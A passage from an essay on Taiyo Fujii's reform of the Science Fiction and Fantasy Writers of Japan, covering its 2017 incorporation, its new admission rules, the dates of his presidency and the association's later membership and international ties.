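Fujii also belonged to SFWA, the American association now called the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. According to the SF Encyclopedia, writers founded it in 1965 as a professional guild to keep members informed about the business and help them deal with publishers. Fujii attended several of its business meetings and told William that he took ideas from them while reforming SFWJ. He recalled that SFWA had just moved to the West Coast and incorporated as a nonprofit, and was discussing what new functions it should have. He saw that much of this would benefit writers and thought SFWJ should imitate it.

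His memory fits the American records fairly well. SFWA dates its reincorporation as a nonprofit to 2014, the year before he became president of the Japanese association. *SFWA Plans Bylaws Revisions*, on the science fiction news site File 770, mentions that the reincorporation was in California. "Reincorporation" is the more exact word because SFWA had been incorporated before.

SFWA's website lists services that must have seemed very different from hot-spring trips, including an emergency medical fund, a legal fund, model contracts, a committee that handles writers' grievances and a programme for authors' estates. The last is somewhat like the Japan Writers Association's care of graves. Fujii had spent years as an employee before he wrote for a living, and he had left his last job because overwork made him ill, so he may have been quick to notice what freelance writers lack. This is a guess,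 since he mentions only the benefit to writers in general. William does not report that SFWJ later created its own medical or legal fund.

### The corporation of 2017

SFWJ became a general incorporated association (*ippan shadan hōjin*) on 24 August 2017. William calls Fujii the driving force behind the change. *Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan*, an entry in the fandom encyclopedia Fancyclopedia 3, gives the same date.

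Japan introduced this legal form in a reform that took effect in December 2008 and created two kinds of association, "general" and "public interest". That year, the Information Processing Society of Japan told its members that it had been preparing to apply for public-interest status, mainly for the tax treatment, but had concluded that the advantage was small in its case and the risk serious. If the authorities later withdrew the status, the society would have to give much of its accumulated property to other bodies. The Information Science and Technology Association, which became a general association in 2012, told its members that it would get no tax privileges but would have more freedom to earn money. Its voting members became members of the corporation in the legal sense, and its directors could not send proxies to board meetings.

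Those two societies were already corporations under the older law, so SFWJ had more to gain. A club without legal personality generally can't own property or make a contract in its own name, so an officer has to do so on its behalf. A corporation can do both itself, and its property and contracts remain in place when the president changes. This would have been useful in the Tokuma affair. Incorporation makes it easier to put a sponsor's promise in writing between two organizations, though it doesn't oblige the sponsor to stay.

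It also brings legal duties, whereas a social club can leave its rules to custom. A change in California's nonprofit law invalidated part of SFWA's bylaws, and its board had to ask a lawyer to review the rest and ask members to vote on amendments.

Candidates for admission still needed three recommendations or the Taisho to be considered, but the decision moved to an elected board, which consults the members first. Opponents can still make their case, but a third of the voters can no longer block an admission. The board could be just as exclusive as the old assembly, but a few identifiable people are now responsible for a refusal, and members can vote them out.

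Ōhara had wanted a corporation, a board and practical support for members. Fujii's reform clearly established the corporation and the board, but there is much less evidence about the support.

### When his presidency ended

Lists of SFWJ's presidents give Fujii's term as 2015 to 2018, while William gives it as "2015 and 2016". The longer term is almost certainly right. William himself credits Fujii with incorporating SFWJ during his tenure, and the incorporation took place in August 2017. A summary based on SFWJ's website also still listed him as president in March 2018. The novelist Jōji Hayashi succeeded him in 2018.

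The shorter dates may reflect the usual two-year term. The lists show that every president from Ōhara to Tōno served two years, and a term of that length for Fujii would have covered 2015 and 2016 and ended during 2017. He stayed for a third year, when SFWJ incorporated, possibly to see the change through, although no source gives his reason.

### SFWJ after the reform

Ōmori joined in January 2021, more than three years after incorporation. By then Hayashi had also served as president, and the voice actress and essayist Haruna Ikezawa held the post. The new rules made it easier for Ōmori to be admitted, but he did not join under Fujii. William does not say when Ōmori applied again or whether anyone had to persuade him.

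SFWJ had meanwhile honoured Ōmori again, although he was still not a member. He and Kusaka, who had been a member for some twenty years, shared a Special Prize for editing a twelve-volume series of the year's best Japanese science fiction, according to Pineda's *40th Nihon SF Taishō Awards Honor Late Authors Hideo Azuma, Taku Mayumura*. Ōmori later sat on the jury with Hayashi and Ikezawa, according to File 770's *45th Japan SF Grand Prize* (2025). Azuma and others who had resigned, though, had still not rejoined when William wrote in 2023.

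By then SFWJ had more than 400 members. William presents the figure as a sign of health but gives no earlier total, so it's unclear how much of the growth came after 2017. He has better evidence that the membership is varied. SFWJ turned him down when he applied after publishing his first novel in 2015, though he acknowledges he had no recommendations. It accepted him in 2020, and he is its only member who writes fiction in English. Another member, Lu Qiucha, writes in Chinese. Takano, once an outsider herself, hopes that members will now pursue their own aims and leave alone the people they dislike.

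SFWJ has also formed ties with the new Science Fiction Writers Union of the Republic of Korea and admitted an employee of the Future Affairs Administration, a Chinese company that promotes Chinese science fiction abroad. It had earlier held two international symposiums. The first, in 1970, brought Arthur C. Clarke, Brian Aldiss and several Soviet guests to Japan during the Cold War, and the second, in 2013, travelled from Hiroshima to Fukushima. Having foreign colleagues as ordinary members is a more lasting connection than these occasional events with famous visitors.

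Fujii had contacts of his own in some of the same places. According to his biography on Future SF, he built strong connections with science fiction communities around the world as president. Author biographies often make such claims, but this one also gives an example: "Just Like Migratory Birds" first appeared in Chinese, as part of the Future Affairs Administration's New Year gala. He was a member of SFWA, and during his first year as president he paid his own way to the Worldcon in Spokane. William credits the later ties to SFWJ and does not mention Fujii in connection with them, though Fujii could plausibly have introduced some of these people to the association.
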